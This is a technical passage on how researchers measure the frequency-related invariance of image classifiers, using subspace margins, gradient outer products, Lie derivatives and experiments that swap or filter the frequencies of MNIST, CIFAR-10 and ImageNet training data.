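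Resolution may explain part of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The finest pattern in a 32-pixel picture has 31 half-waves across. In a 224-pixel picture, the patterns along the diagonal with up to 31 half-waves all lie in the first two of the 14 blocks. If objects fill a similar share of the picture in both datasets, the entire CIFAR-10 curve corresponds to the leftmost seventh of the ImageNet curve. A "high frequency" in CIFAR-10 could then be the edge of a wing or a wheel, which is useful for telling airplanes from trucks. Shrinking a photograph without blurring it first can also turn detail too fine for the small picture into spurious high-frequency patterns, and these may carry information about the label.

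As a control, the group repeated the measurements for LeNet on MNIST and DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10 with random perpendicular directions instead of the DCT patterns. They arranged these directions in a grid of the same shape and used the same block settings. The margins were of the same order of magnitude in every block, as the theory of random subspaces predicts. On MNIST, this is good evidence that the rising curve reflects the frequencies themselves, because the network, the search method and the number of dimensions were unchanged.

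The control is less informative on CIFAR-10, where the curve is nearly flat in both bases. A flat curve could come from a network that uses features at every frequency, or from one whose few useful directions each mix many frequencies. Filtering the training images, which the group also tried, is a better way to distinguish these cases.

### Why the DCT

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues gave several reasons for their choice besides its apparent fit with the features of the datasets. Sliding a block along the diagonal gives a simple one-dimensional plot from coarse to fine. Earlier research on robustness had also used the DCT, and it avoids the complex numbers of the Fourier transform, a similar decomposition into waves. They acknowledged that a basis better aligned with the features would probably show a sharper transition from small to large margins, but such a basis is difficult to find without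 knowing the features.

They also pointed out that the DCT approximates the Karhunen–Loève transform, the rotation that makes the coefficients of a set of pictures uncorrelated. This is a good reason to use the DCT for compressing images, but a weaker one for studying classifiers, because the Karhunen–Loève transform ignores the labels and ranks directions by how much the pictures vary along them. In the earlier two-pixel example, it would rank the noisy second pixel above the informative first one. The best evidence that DCT bands suit MNIST is that the contrast appears with them and disappears in a random basis.

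### Adding one wave at a time

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested frequencies without searching for the decision boundary. They added a single Fourier wave of fixed size and random sign to pictures and recorded how often the network gave a wrong label. They repeated this for each frequency and plotted the error rates as a map. The waves had an L2 norm of 4 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on ImageNet. On both datasets, normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies.

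Most of what the published ImageNet map shows as high frequency is low frequency on the 2020 margin curve. This is why the map seems to contradict the curve, in which the boundary is closest at low frequencies. The map covers only the central 63 by 63 frequencies, or waves with at most 31 full cycles across the picture in either direction. A wave with 31 cycles has 62 half-waves, so the map reaches only as far as the fourth of the 14 DCT blocks.

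The two results also differ at the lowest frequencies, which hardly affected the networks in the noise test. The first DCT block contains patterns with up to 15 half-waves in each direction, and the margin search looks for the most damaging combination of them. The noise test adds only one wave, which may be harmless. A network can therefore tolerate a slow brightness gradient and still have a small margin in the block that contains it.

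Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested the full frequency range on ImageNet. They measured the share of predictions that changed when they added a wave that altered each pixel by at most 20/255 of the pixel range. Their four networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones, and the robustness to high frequencies agrees with the margin curve. In most cases, a fully connected network trained on smaller images did not share the convolutional networks' sensitivity to particular frequencies, so convolution may contribute to the pattern.

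Their comparisons also show why waves make better axes than pixels. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 10/255, the most damaging wave changed between 51% and 82% of predictions, depending on the network. Random noise with the same limit changed between 5% and 8%, and changing one pixel as far as its range allowed changed almost none. The wave and the single-pixel change are similar in length, at about 1.5 for the wave and at most 1.7 for changing all three colour values of one pixel.

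The main weakness of these tests, as of other fixed-size attacks, is that one size does not suit every network. On MNIST, even the most damaging wave changed only 0.4% of LeNet's predictions at a limit of 30/255, so LeNet's map shows almost nothing about which frequencies matter. The margin measurements on a LeNet, however, showed a clear contrast.

### Attacks within a band

One can also restrict an ordinary adversarial attack to certain frequencies. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) did this with the DCT in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, attacking ImageNet networks on 1,000 pictures from a 2017 competition. They limited untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, to 16/255 per pixel and kept only low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies. They measured the success rate, which is the share of pictures that the attack can push across the boundary within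 this limit.

Low-frequency attacks always succeeded more often than attacks in the other bands. They also did better than attacks restricted to the same number of random frequencies, so their success wasn't just due to having fewer dimensions to search. On a normally trained network, the unrestricted attack did better still, as expected from a search with more freedom. Low-frequency attacks had a clear advantage over unrestricted ones only against networks with defences based on adversarial training.

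*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) had already reported that adversarial examples are much denser at low frequencies, and that perturbing only the high frequencies does not have the same benefit. It tested this with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which, like DeepFool, tries to keep the perturbation small. The low-frequency search consistently came close to the best perturbation.

These attacks support the ordering of frequencies in the ImageNet margin curve, but not the size of the differences. Sharma and colleagues found that their result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. They argued that a 32-pixel image lacks the rich frequency spectrum of a larger photograph, which fits the explanation that the CIFAR-10 curve is flat because of the images' resolution.

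### Learned masks

A Fourier mask removes the frequencies in a picture that a trained network can do without. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks*, Karantzas, Besier and colleagues (2022) multiplied each frequency of a picture by an adjustable mask value, converted the result back to pixels and gave it to a trained network. They held the network's weights fixed and adjusted only the mask. One part of the objective penalised any change in the network's loss, and the other penalised the sum of the absolute mask values, which pushes most of them to zero.

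The group trained a VGG11 network on greyscale pictures from five ImageNet classes. They learned a separate mask for each picture, and each mask kept very few frequencies. People could not recognise the masked pictures, which looked like textures, but the network classified them as accurately as the originals. When only the frequencies that the mask had removed were kept, people could still recognise the pictures, but the network's performance fell by about 45%.

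If a frequency is missing from the mask, the network doesn't need it for this picture, but the margin in that direction may still be small. Removing a frequency moves the picture by exactly the amount of that frequency it contains, so removing a faint pattern is a very short move. The mask may leave out such a pattern even if adding a little more of it would change the label.

In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) asked whether attacks target the frequencies a network needs. For each picture, they learned one frequency mask that preserved the correct label and another that preserved the wrong label after an attack. With a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the average cosine similarity between the two masks was just under 0.5, where 1 means the masks are proportional. The similarity varied widely between pictures,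 with standard deviations above 0.25. A nonlinear measure of correlation gave values above 0.6 for all three attacks, with a P-value of 0.01.

The overlap is thus substantial but far from complete. Karantzas and colleagues found that applying a clean picture's mask to the attacked version restored the network's original performance, so the attack must have depended at least partly on frequencies that the mask removes. Basile and colleagues also applied their method to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. Masks are therefore not limited to convolutional networks, the only type the 2020 margin curves describe.

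### Most image energy is at low frequencies

The main objection to the margin curves is that their rise might reflect the energy of the pictures and have little to do with the label. The energy of a picture in a band is the sum of its squared coefficients there. In the two-by-two example, the uniform pattern accounts for 100 of the 120 units of energy. Yin and colleagues averaged the spectra of the CIFAR-10 validation pictures and found a similar concentration at low frequencies. A perturbation of a given length may therefore be small relative to a picture's coarse content but many times larger than its fine content.

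Dividing each margin by the picture's own amplitude in the band (the square root of its energy there) leaves the low-frequency margins small and makes the high-frequency margins even larger, so the MNIST and ImageNet curves would become steeper and the level CIFAR-10 curve would start to rise. On this relative scale, the networks look even more invariant to fine patterns.

But energy can also affect what a network learns. Suppose a picture has one low-frequency and one high-frequency coefficient, with the values 10 and 1 for the label "plus" and −10 and −1 for "minus". If a linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes the single gradient step described earlier, its weights are proportional to 10 and 1. With weights of 10 and 1, a "plus" picture has a score of 10·10 + 1·1 = 101, and the margin formula gives 101/10 = 10.1 along the low frequency and 101/1 = 101 along the high frequency.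 The boundary is ten times further away along the high frequency, although either coefficient alone is enough to identify the label perfectly.

A different learner can produce the opposite result from the same pair of average values. Suppose each coefficient has independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to its average value, so both are equally reliable. The linear classifier with the fewest errors divides each average by the variance of its noise, which gives weights proportional to 0.1 and 1. The score at the average "plus" picture is then 2, and the margins are 20 along the low frequency and 2 along the high frequency. The energy of the pictures could therefore explain a rising curve only in combination with a training method that favours large coefficients.

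The CIFAR-10 results are evidence that energy is not the whole explanation. A common approximation is that the amplitude of a wave in a photograph is inversely proportional to its frequency. Frequency increases about eightfold from the middle of the first CIFAR-10 block to the middle of the last, so a classifier like the one trained for a single step should have margins about eight times larger at the fine end. The same calculation gives a factor of about 29 on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 curve is nearly level, which does not fit the prediction. Either the fine patterns in CIFAR-10 carry enough extra information to compensate for their low energy, or longer training of a deep network reduces the advantage of large coefficients.

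On ImageNet, networks could plausibly be insensitive to high frequencies because these have little energy, rather than because they carry no information about the label. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on images severely filtered to keep only high frequencies, and the networks labelled about half of them correctly. High-frequency directions are therefore discriminative on ImageNet, even though the decision boundary of a normally trained network is far away along them. Such a network may rely more on strong features than on faint ones, which is a different inductive bias from invariance to useless directions.

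Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also swapped the low and high frequencies of the training pictures, but this cannot separate the two explanations because it moves the energy and the label information together. A more direct test would rescale the pictures so that every frequency had the same average energy, train new networks on them and measure the margins again. If the curve still rose, differences in energy could not be the cause.

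### Weight penalties as another possible cause

The shape of the curves may also depend on weight decay (L2 regularisation), a standard part of training that penalises large weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ for their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Lu (2025) argued in *Frequency Regularization* that this penalty acts as a low-pass filter, which suppresses high frequencies and lets low ones through.

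Lu trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured the frequency content of its filters, most of which are 3 by 3 grids of weights. Without a penalty, the filters' high-frequency energy increased during training by about 4.5 times its initial value. With a weight decay of 10⁻³, it increased by only 1.4 times. However, weight decay shrinks weights at every frequency, and this measure compares high-frequency energy only with its own starting value, so some or all of the difference could come from smaller weights overall rather than a preference for low frequencies.

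The robustness tests in the same work are also hard to reconcile with the filter explanation. The network trained with weight decay coped better with low-resolution pictures, as expected if it relied less on fine detail. But its accuracy fell faster than that of the network trained without weight decay when Lu added Gaussian noise. Most of this noise's energy lies outside the lowest frequencies because it is spread evenly over all of them, so a network that ignored high frequencies should have tolerated it better. Lu suggests that the network with weight decay had become too specialised in clean, smooth pictures. Measuring the subspace margins of both networks would show directly whether weight decay moves the boundary away at high frequencies.

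## Measures based on gradients and on transformations of the input

A boundary search requires a subspace, and frequency bands are only a guess about which directions a network uses. The network's gradients can provide the directions instead, and each gradient takes a single backward pass to compute.

### The average gradient outer product

The outer product of a gradient with itself is a square table. The entry in row i and column j is the gradient's i-th value times its j-th value. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, define the average gradient outer product of a function f as the mean of these tables over the data:

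A = average of ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ

The average squared slope of f along a unit vector z is zᵀAz. The eigenvectors of A are perpendicular, and each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. Small perturbations along the top eigenvector therefore change the output most, on average over the data.

Suppose f responds to a single direction u of length 1, so that f(x) = g(u·x) for some curve g. By the chain rule, the gradient at x is g′(u·x)·u, a multiple of u at every input. Averaging the outer products of these gradients gives A = c·uuᵀ, where c is the average of g′(u·x)². Multiplying A by u gives c·u, because u·u = 1, and multiplying it by any direction perpendicular to u gives zero. Whatever the shape of g, u is therefore the only eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue, unless g is flat at every data point.

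Tansley and colleagues also state that a function varies only within a subspace if and only if its gradient lies in that subspace at every possible input. The matrix is computed from only some inputs, so a zero eigenvalue shows that f has no slope along the corresponding direction at those inputs, but f may still change along it at other inputs.

Engineers were already using this matrix to simplify physical models, under the name "active subspace", when *Active Subspace of Neural Networks* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) applied it to image classifiers. The paper contrasts it with principal component analysis, which finds the same directions as the Karhunen–Loève transform and so favours the noisy pixel in the two-pixel example. The gradient matrix of the upright classifier puts the informative pixel first, because the score does not depend on the noisy one. Cui and colleagues also searched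 for a single perturbation that would fool a network on many CIFAR-10 pictures, guiding each step with the top eigenvector of the matrix computed from gradients of the loss. Their success rate was around 20% higher than existing methods achieved, so at least some sensitive directions are common to many pictures.

### Where gradients and margins agree

A linear classifier with weights w has the same gradient everywhere, so A = wwᵀ. The average squared slopes along perpendicular axes of a subspace V sum to ‖Pw‖², where P is the orthogonal projection onto V, and the subspace margin is |w·x|/‖Pw‖. Both measures therefore rank subspaces in the same order of sensitivity. For a neural network, the slope gives only the first step of the constrained DeepFool search.

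Measuring the bias toward invariance requires checking whether the top eigenvector matches the discriminative direction. Counting zero eigenvalues is not enough, because every linear classifier in 100 dimensions has 99 of them, including one that relies mostly on noise. For the logistic regression trained on one useful and 99 noisy directions, the vector of noise weights was 0.065 times as long as the useful weight, so the top eigenvector tilts about 4 degrees away from the useful direction. The average squared slopes along the 99 noise axes add up to 0.4% of the average squared slope along the useful axis.

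Saturation can reverse the ranking of directions. An example is the score tanh(5x₁) + 0.01·x₂, where tanh rises steeply around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. In the two-pixel dataset x₁ is always 1 or −1, where the curve is almost flat, and the slope along x₁ is only 0.0009. The slope along x₂ is 0.01, so the gradient matrix ranks the vertical direction far above the horizontal one. But from the point (1, 0) the boundary is 1 unit away horizontally and about 100 units away vertically. Probabilities also level off when a network is confident, which is a good reason to take gradients of the scores instead.

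Curvature can also reverse it. The wavy classifier from the same example has the score x₁ + 0.9·sin(5x₂). Its average squared slope is 1 along x₁ and, if x₂ is spread evenly, about 10 along x₂. But the vertical margin is infinite at every training point, so each measure captures something that the other does not.

With more than two labels, one usually adds the matrices for the separate scores. This sum can be large along a direction that raises all the scores equally and so never changes the label. Taking the gradient of the difference between the two highest scores avoids this problem.

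Local gradients are also a poor guide to how a network behaves under a multi-step attack. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) measured how much the gradient's direction changed between successive steps of a PGD attack. In a network adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 0.1, successive gradients pointed in similar directions throughout the attack. In a network trained with perturbations of up to 0.2, their directions were much less similar at first. The study concludes that strong robustness does not require the gradient to keep a steady direction.

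A practical compromise is to use the eigenvectors of the gradient matrix as the directions and measure the margins along them on separate images. This avoids random subspaces, which hide the contrast, and does not require assuming that frequency bands fit the network.

### Gradients and learned features

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, made a stronger claim about a layer's weight matrix W. The matrix WᵀW determines how strongly the layer amplifies each direction of its input. According to their "neural feature ansatz" (an ansatz is an assumed form that is tested afterwards), training makes WᵀW proportional to the average gradient outer product taken with respect to that layer's input. If this holds for the first layer, the layer shrinks the input along directions that hardly affect the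 output.

They trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks, and the median correlation between the two matrices was above 0.85. For the first layers of networks trained on four face-recognition tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, it was at least 0.97. By the time the group published the work in *Science* as *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (2024), they had also tested convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers.

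Some of this agreement follows from the chain rule. The gradient with respect to the input equals Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to the first layer's output, so the slope is zero along any direction that W removes. The ansatz also claims that the later layers preserve the relative weights W gives to different directions, which is not always true. Tansley and colleagues give the counterexample of a network that computes max(x₁, 0) + max(x₂, 0) on inputs spread evenly around zero. Its first layer weights all directions equally, but the average squared slope is three times as large along the diagonal (1, 1) as along (1, −1). They also prove a version of the ansatz for deep networks without nonlinear operations, in which the gradient matrix is raised to a power that depends on the number of layers.

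*The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) calls the ansatz an educated guess and constructs training settings in which its predictions are nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights. The paper replaces the ansatz with a formula that must hold wherever training with weight decay has converged. *Feature Learning as Alignment* (Beaglehole et al., 2024) instead traces the ansatz to an alignment that gradient descent produces. This dispute is about how weights come to reflect gradients, so the gradient matrix is just as valid a measurement if the ansatz is wrong.

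One experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues tests whether slopes predict the effect of large changes. They trained a network to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. The network reached 90.79% accuracy, and the diagonal of the gradient matrix was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.66%, while replacing the eye region lowered it by 27.22%. Saturation evidently did not distort the measure here, although the diagonal treats pixels one at a time and does not capture patterns that combine them.

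The group also used the matrix in kernel machines, which compare new inputs with the training examples and normally treat all input directions alike. Their "recursive feature machine" trains a kernel machine, computes its gradient matrix, uses the matrix to stretch the sensitive input directions and shrink the others, and trains again. In tests by Boix-Adsera and colleagues on 120 tabular datasets, this raised average accuracy modestly, from 83.71% to 85.10%. Learners other than neural networks can therefore also acquire invariance to unhelpful directions.

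The "expected gradient outer product" in *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) has a similar name but is built from gradients with respect to the weights, so it ranks changes to the network rather than changes to the picture.

### Shared curved directions

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) used the curvature of the decision boundary to look for sensitive directions. For LeNet and NiN, two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, they found the boundary point nearest to each of 1,000 images and measured the boundary's curvature there. The boundary was almost flat in most directions. They then combined the most curved directions for 100 training images into one 200-dimensional subspace. On LeNet, the boundary was also strongly curved along the leading directions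 of this subspace near images not used to choose them.

Curvature and sensitivity are connected because the shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary meets it at a right angle. Where the boundary curves along some direction, the perpendicular tilts into that direction as one moves along it, so the shortest perturbations of other images can have a component in that direction. Sensitivity doesn't require curvature, though, because a flat boundary can also be close to an image. A linear classifier, for example, has a flat boundary but is still sensitive along its weight vector.

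Fawzi and colleagues concluded that the networks are highly vulnerable inside the 200-dimensional subspace and have learned to be invariant outside it. LeNet did tolerate noise outside the subspace much better than noise inside it. However, the part of an adversarial perturbation inside the subspace has only 0.64 of the full perturbation's length on LeNet and 0.60 on NiN. Because the squared lengths of the parts inside and outside add up to the squared length of the whole, the subspace holds about 41% of the perturbation on LeNet and 36% on NiN. For random noise the figure is about 6%, as expected from 200 dimensions out of 3,072. The shared directions are thus about six times as important as chance would predict, but they do not contain most of the sensitivity.

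The noise test looks more decisive because noise confined to 200 dimensions is more concentrated than noise spread over the other 2,872. If 41% of a linear score's squared weights lie inside the 200 dimensions, noise of the same length typically changes the score about three times as much inside as outside. Even then, 59% of the squared weights lie outside, so "invariant" is too strong a word for the remaining directions.

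### Sensitive directions without input gradients

In August 2026, Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, described a way to find sensitive directions without differentiating with respect to the input. It relies on the ReLU, an operation in most networks of this kind that replaces the negative values in a layer with zero. If z lists the values in layer ℓ before this operation and σ(z) lists them after it, the direction for that layer is

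ψ = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ···W_ℓᵀ(σ(z) − z)

The bracket contains the change that the ReLU made, and the transposed weight matrices turn this change back into a pattern of pixels. The calculation resembles a backward pass that skips the ReLUs. It gives one direction per ReLU layer, and the directions differ from image to image.

Johnson and Rim tested a small convolutional network on MNIST, whose pictures have 784 pixels. After they rewrote its pooling layers as ReLU layers, the method gave seven directions per picture. AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, succeeded on 28.01% of pictures with perturbations up to a tenth as long as the picture. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the span of the picture's seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing the part in a random seven-dimensional subspace lowered it only to 25.42%.

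The subspace clearly matters, but two thirds does not measure its share of the network's sensitivity, because a perturbation that only just crosses the boundary stops working if it loses a small part of its length in the right direction. Even the random subspace, with less than 1% of the dimensions, undid about 9% of the successful attacks. In the reverse test, Johnson and Rim moved pictures along the seven directions one at a time, up to three times as far as the attack was allowed to go. This changed 7.79% of labels, compared with 1.88% for random directions. Searching for the shortest combination of the seven directions that changes the label would give their subspace margin, which can be compared directly with other margins.

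Johnson and Rim point out that the directions show where the network amplifies its input rather than where the boundary lies. They do not claim that the result carries over to larger images.

### Transformed copies

A rotation moves every picture in a different direction, so none of the measures above directly tests whether a network is invariant to rotation. For linear networks, however, invariance to a linear transformation is equivalent to invariance to a fixed set of directions. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) write the network as a matrix W and the transformation as a matrix T. The network is invariant exactly when W(I − T) = 0, where I is the identity matrix. It must therefore ignore every difference between a picture and its transformed copy, and these differences form a subspace. If T swaps two pixels, for example, the subspace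 is the single direction (1, −1), and the network must give both pixels the same weight.

A nonlinear network can be invariant to a transformation even if no fixed direction in input space leaves its output unchanged for every input. For example, swapping the pixels x₁ and x₂ doesn't change the score x₁·x₂, but moving the input along any fixed direction changes it for some images. Measuring this kind of invariance requires transforming real images and comparing the network's outputs.

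*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measures invariance by averaging a network's output over all transformed copies of a picture and then measuring how far the output for each copy lies from that average. It reports the mean distance over many pictures, which is zero for perfect invariance. If the distance is the squared difference, the result is the variance of the output over the copies. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) applies this kind of variance to individual units inside a network to show where invariance arises.

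The measured value depends on the scale of the network's output. If a score is 2, 1, 2 and 3 for the four quarter turns of a picture, its variance is 0.5. Dividing all the network's scores by ten leaves every label and every margin unchanged but reduces the variance to 0.005. Kvinge and colleagues therefore divide by the typical distance between different pictures when they compare internal representations. Even then, networks that start from pretrained weights can look more or less invariant than networks that start from random ones, depending on which distance one uses.

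Their most important warning is that a network with random weights can be more invariant than one that has learned invariance or has it built in, because a network that responds weakly to every change in its input also responds weakly to rotation. The same effect may explain why some networks seem invariant on pictures quite unlike their training data. Low variance is therefore evidence of a useful bias only if the network still distinguishes pictures that should have different labels. Searching for different inputs with equal outputs tests this more directly.

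*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) divides the network's response to transformations that leave the label unchanged by its response to generic changes. General insensitivity lowers both responses, so a small ratio is better evidence that the network ignores these transformations in particular. The thesis finds that such invariances develop gradually from layer to layer in deep networks.

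### The Lie derivative

Gruver and colleagues' *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) replaces finite rotations with infinitesimal ones. Let T_t be a rotation by angle t. For an output f that should be invariant, the Lie derivative is the rate at which f(T_t(x)) changes with t at t = 0. By the chain rule, this equals ∇f(x)·v(x), where v(x) is the rate at which the picture x changes as it begins to turn. This measure averages the squared slope of f along v(x), which depends on the picture, whereas the gradient matrix averages it along one fixed direction.

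The method also covers equivariance, where a change in the input should produce a corresponding change in the output. For example, a box drawn around an object should move when the object does. Averaging the size of the Lie derivative over the data gives the "local equivariance error". Because derivatives obey the chain rule, this error can be split into contributions from each layer, which is not possible with output variance. *Local Equivariance Error-Based Metrics for Evaluating Sampling-Frequency-Independent Property of Neural Network* (2025) has since adapted the error to changes in sampling frequency.

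A small Lie derivative does not guarantee invariance to large transformations, and its inventors call it only a proxy for such invariance. A network trained only on small rotations could have a derivative of zero for upright pictures and still fail on pictures rotated by 45 degrees. Conversely, a network whose output stays the same under whole-pixel shifts can have a nonzero derivative, because shifting a picture by a fraction of a pixel requires interpolation, which may change the output.

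### Changing one token

Text cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount, because a language model receives it as a sequence of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words). The discrete counterpart of a slope is the number of positions at which replacing a single token can change the output, averaged over many texts. In "the film was not good", replacing "not" with "very" or "good" with "bad" reverses the sentiment, while replacing "film" with "play" does not. A low-sensitivity bias in transformers, the architecture behind most language models, would mean that among the functions that fit the training texts, training tends to find those whose output can be changed by a single replacement at only a few positions.

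Such counts can miss changes that cancel out. Replacing both "not" and "good" gives "the film was very bad", which has the original sentiment again.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues provide a test case with a known answer, although it uses kernel machines rather than language models. Each input has 50 coordinates, each with two possible values, and the label depends on whether the product of two, three or four of these coordinates is positive. Flipping a single coordinate changes the label if and only if that coordinate is in the product. Recursive feature machines learned the task, and their gradient matrices singled out the relevant coordinates. Gradients can therefore identify the positions that matter even when the inputs are discrete.

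### Comparison of the measures

| Measure | Needs | Returns | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace margin | A chosen subspace and a search for each input | Distance to the nearest label change found | Score changes that leave the label alone; closer boundary points that the search overlooks |
| Average gradient outer product | One gradient per input and score | Directions ranked by average squared slope | Boundaries beyond a flat region; whether a slope ever changes the label |
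| Shared curved directions | Nearest boundary points and second derivatives | A subspace in which the boundary bends for many inputs | Sensitivity along flat parts of the boundary |
| Directions from ReLU changes | The weights and one forward pass per input | A few amplified directions for each input | The position of the boundary; changes far from the input |
| Variance over transformed copies | A list of transformations and a distance between outputs | Average spread of the output | The difference between useful invariance and general insensitivity |
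| Lie derivative | A transformation that can start from zero, and gradients | Response to a tiny transformation, split by layer | Failures under large transformations |
| Single-token sensitivity | Replacement tokens and many runs of the model | Number of positions where one change alters the output | Changes to several tokens that cancel out or act only together |

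## Changing the training data to find the cause of invariance

For ordinary MNIST and ImageNet networks, the decision boundary is far from the pictures in the high-frequency bands. The margin curve can't show whether this is because fine patterns help little in predicting the labels or because convolutional networks ignore fine patterns even when the labels depend on them. To find out, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues altered the training pictures, trained the same architectures on them and measured the margins again.

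### Swapping low and high frequencies

To exchange coarse and fine patterns, the group flipped each picture's grid of DCT coefficients vertically and horizontally, then converted the result back to pixels. The coefficient of pattern (i, j) therefore moves to pattern (N − 1 − i, N − 1 − j). For example, the earlier two-by-two picture, with 8 and 6 in its top row and 4 and 2 in its bottom row, has a coefficient of 10 for the uniform pattern and 0 for the checkerboard. The flip swaps these two coefficients and also swaps the other two with each other, so the pixel values become 8 and −6 in the top row and −4 and 2 in the bottom row.

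The swap loses no information, because repeating it restores the original picture. It also preserves the distance between any two pictures. If convolutional networks ignored high frequencies regardless of the data, the margin curve would keep its shape after retraining, but it should reverse if the data determine what the networks ignore.

On MNIST and ImageNet the curve reversed, although not into an exact mirror image of the original. On CIFAR-10 the original curve was nearly flat, so there was little to reverse. The table gives each network's test accuracy on the kind of pictures it was trained on.

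| Dataset | Network | Original pictures | Swapped pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 99.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

The networks had to learn the swapped pictures from scratch. ImageNet networks trained on ordinary photographs labelled at most 0.3% of the swapped pictures correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

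### The imperfect mirror

A fully connected network should produce an exact mirror image, at least on average over many training runs, if its starting weights are random and equally likely to point in any direction. Swapping the first layer's weights in the same way as the pictures then gives the same scores at every step of gradient descent, so neither version of the data has an advantage. If a convolutional network departs from the mirror image, the cause must be its architecture, random variation or some other difference between the training runs.

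Architecture is a plausible cause. The swap turns a uniform grey area into something close to a checkerboard, so neighbouring pixels that were alike now differ sharply. Convolutional filters and pooling layers combine neighbouring pixels, so the swapped pictures are a different kind of input for them, even though the swap preserves the distances between pictures. Judging by the plot scales in the supplement by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, LeNet's largest median margins on MNIST fell from about 50 to between 30 and 40 after the swap, while ResNet-18's stayed near 50.

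The eight-point loss of accuracy on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the two training runs differed. The group did not know the training settings for the pretrained ResNet-50. They trained the swapped version themselves without tuning the settings for the swapped pictures, and stopped after 68 of 90 planned passes through the data to save computation. Convolution may be less suited to these pictures, or the network may have needed more training. The MNIST comparison is cleaner, since the group used the same settings for both versions and accuracy hardly changed.

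### Removing the high frequencies from CIFAR-10

The swap reveals little about CIFAR-10, so the group made a low-pass version of that dataset. They kept the lowest-frequency 16 by 16 block of the 32 by 32 DCT grid, a quarter of the coefficients, and set the rest to zero. A DenseNet-121 trained from scratch on these images had very large margins in the high-frequency bands. It correctly labelled 89.67% of the unfiltered test images, about three percentage points less than the network trained on unfiltered images.

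The group also took the DenseNet-121 it had trained on full pictures and trained it further on the filtered ones for a few passes at a low learning rate. Even without retraining from scratch, its high-frequency margins also became very large, and its accuracy on the original test set was 90.79%.

Despite both results, the networks did not completely ignore the missing frequencies. The network trained from scratch was 89.67% accurate on unfiltered test pictures and 88.51% accurate on filtered ones, so removing fine detail changed its label for at least 1% of the pictures. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 were also slightly more accurate on unfiltered pictures, although they had never seen fine detail in training. Even in the highest band, 5% of the margins were 5.05 or shorter.

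In the reverse test, the DenseNet-121 trained on full pictures labelled only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly. A network trained on full pictures has decision boundaries close to them in the high-frequency directions, so removing a picture's fine detail often moves it across one. Restoring the detail rarely changes the label given by a network trained on filtered pictures, because that network has few boundaries in those directions.

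The size of the drop depends strongly on the architecture. After training on the same full pictures, ResNet-18 labelled 46.99% of the filtered ones correctly and VGG-19 labelled 61.4%. In *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification*, Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) independently tested a ResNet-50 that reached 95.42% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell to 32.12% when they kept only waves with up to eight cycles across the picture, a cut-off close to the 2020 one.

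Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues did the opposite on MNIST, removing the lowest-frequency 14 by 14 block of the 28 by 28 grid. A ResNet-18 trained on the remaining fine detail correctly labelled 98.71% of test digits filtered in the same way. High frequencies are therefore highly discriminative on MNIST, as they are on ImageNet, even though ordinarily trained networks have large margins at these frequencies. They acknowledge in a footnote that a network may not use such information.

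### Forgetting a band and learning it again

The group then tested whether a network keeps boundaries that its current training data no longer require. They trained a DenseNet-121 on two filtered copies of CIFAR-10 together: the low-pass set and a high-pass set that kept only the finest 16 by 16 block. They continued training for 30 passes on the low-pass set alone, then for another 30 on both sets.

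| Training stage | Accuracy on low-pass pictures | Accuracy on high-pass pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets | 86.59% | 57.29% |
| Low-pass set only | 87.81% | 10.01% |
| Both sets again | 86.1% | 59.11% |

With ten classes, 10% is what guessing would give. The 57.29% also confirms that the finest patterns in CIFAR-10 carry information about the labels.

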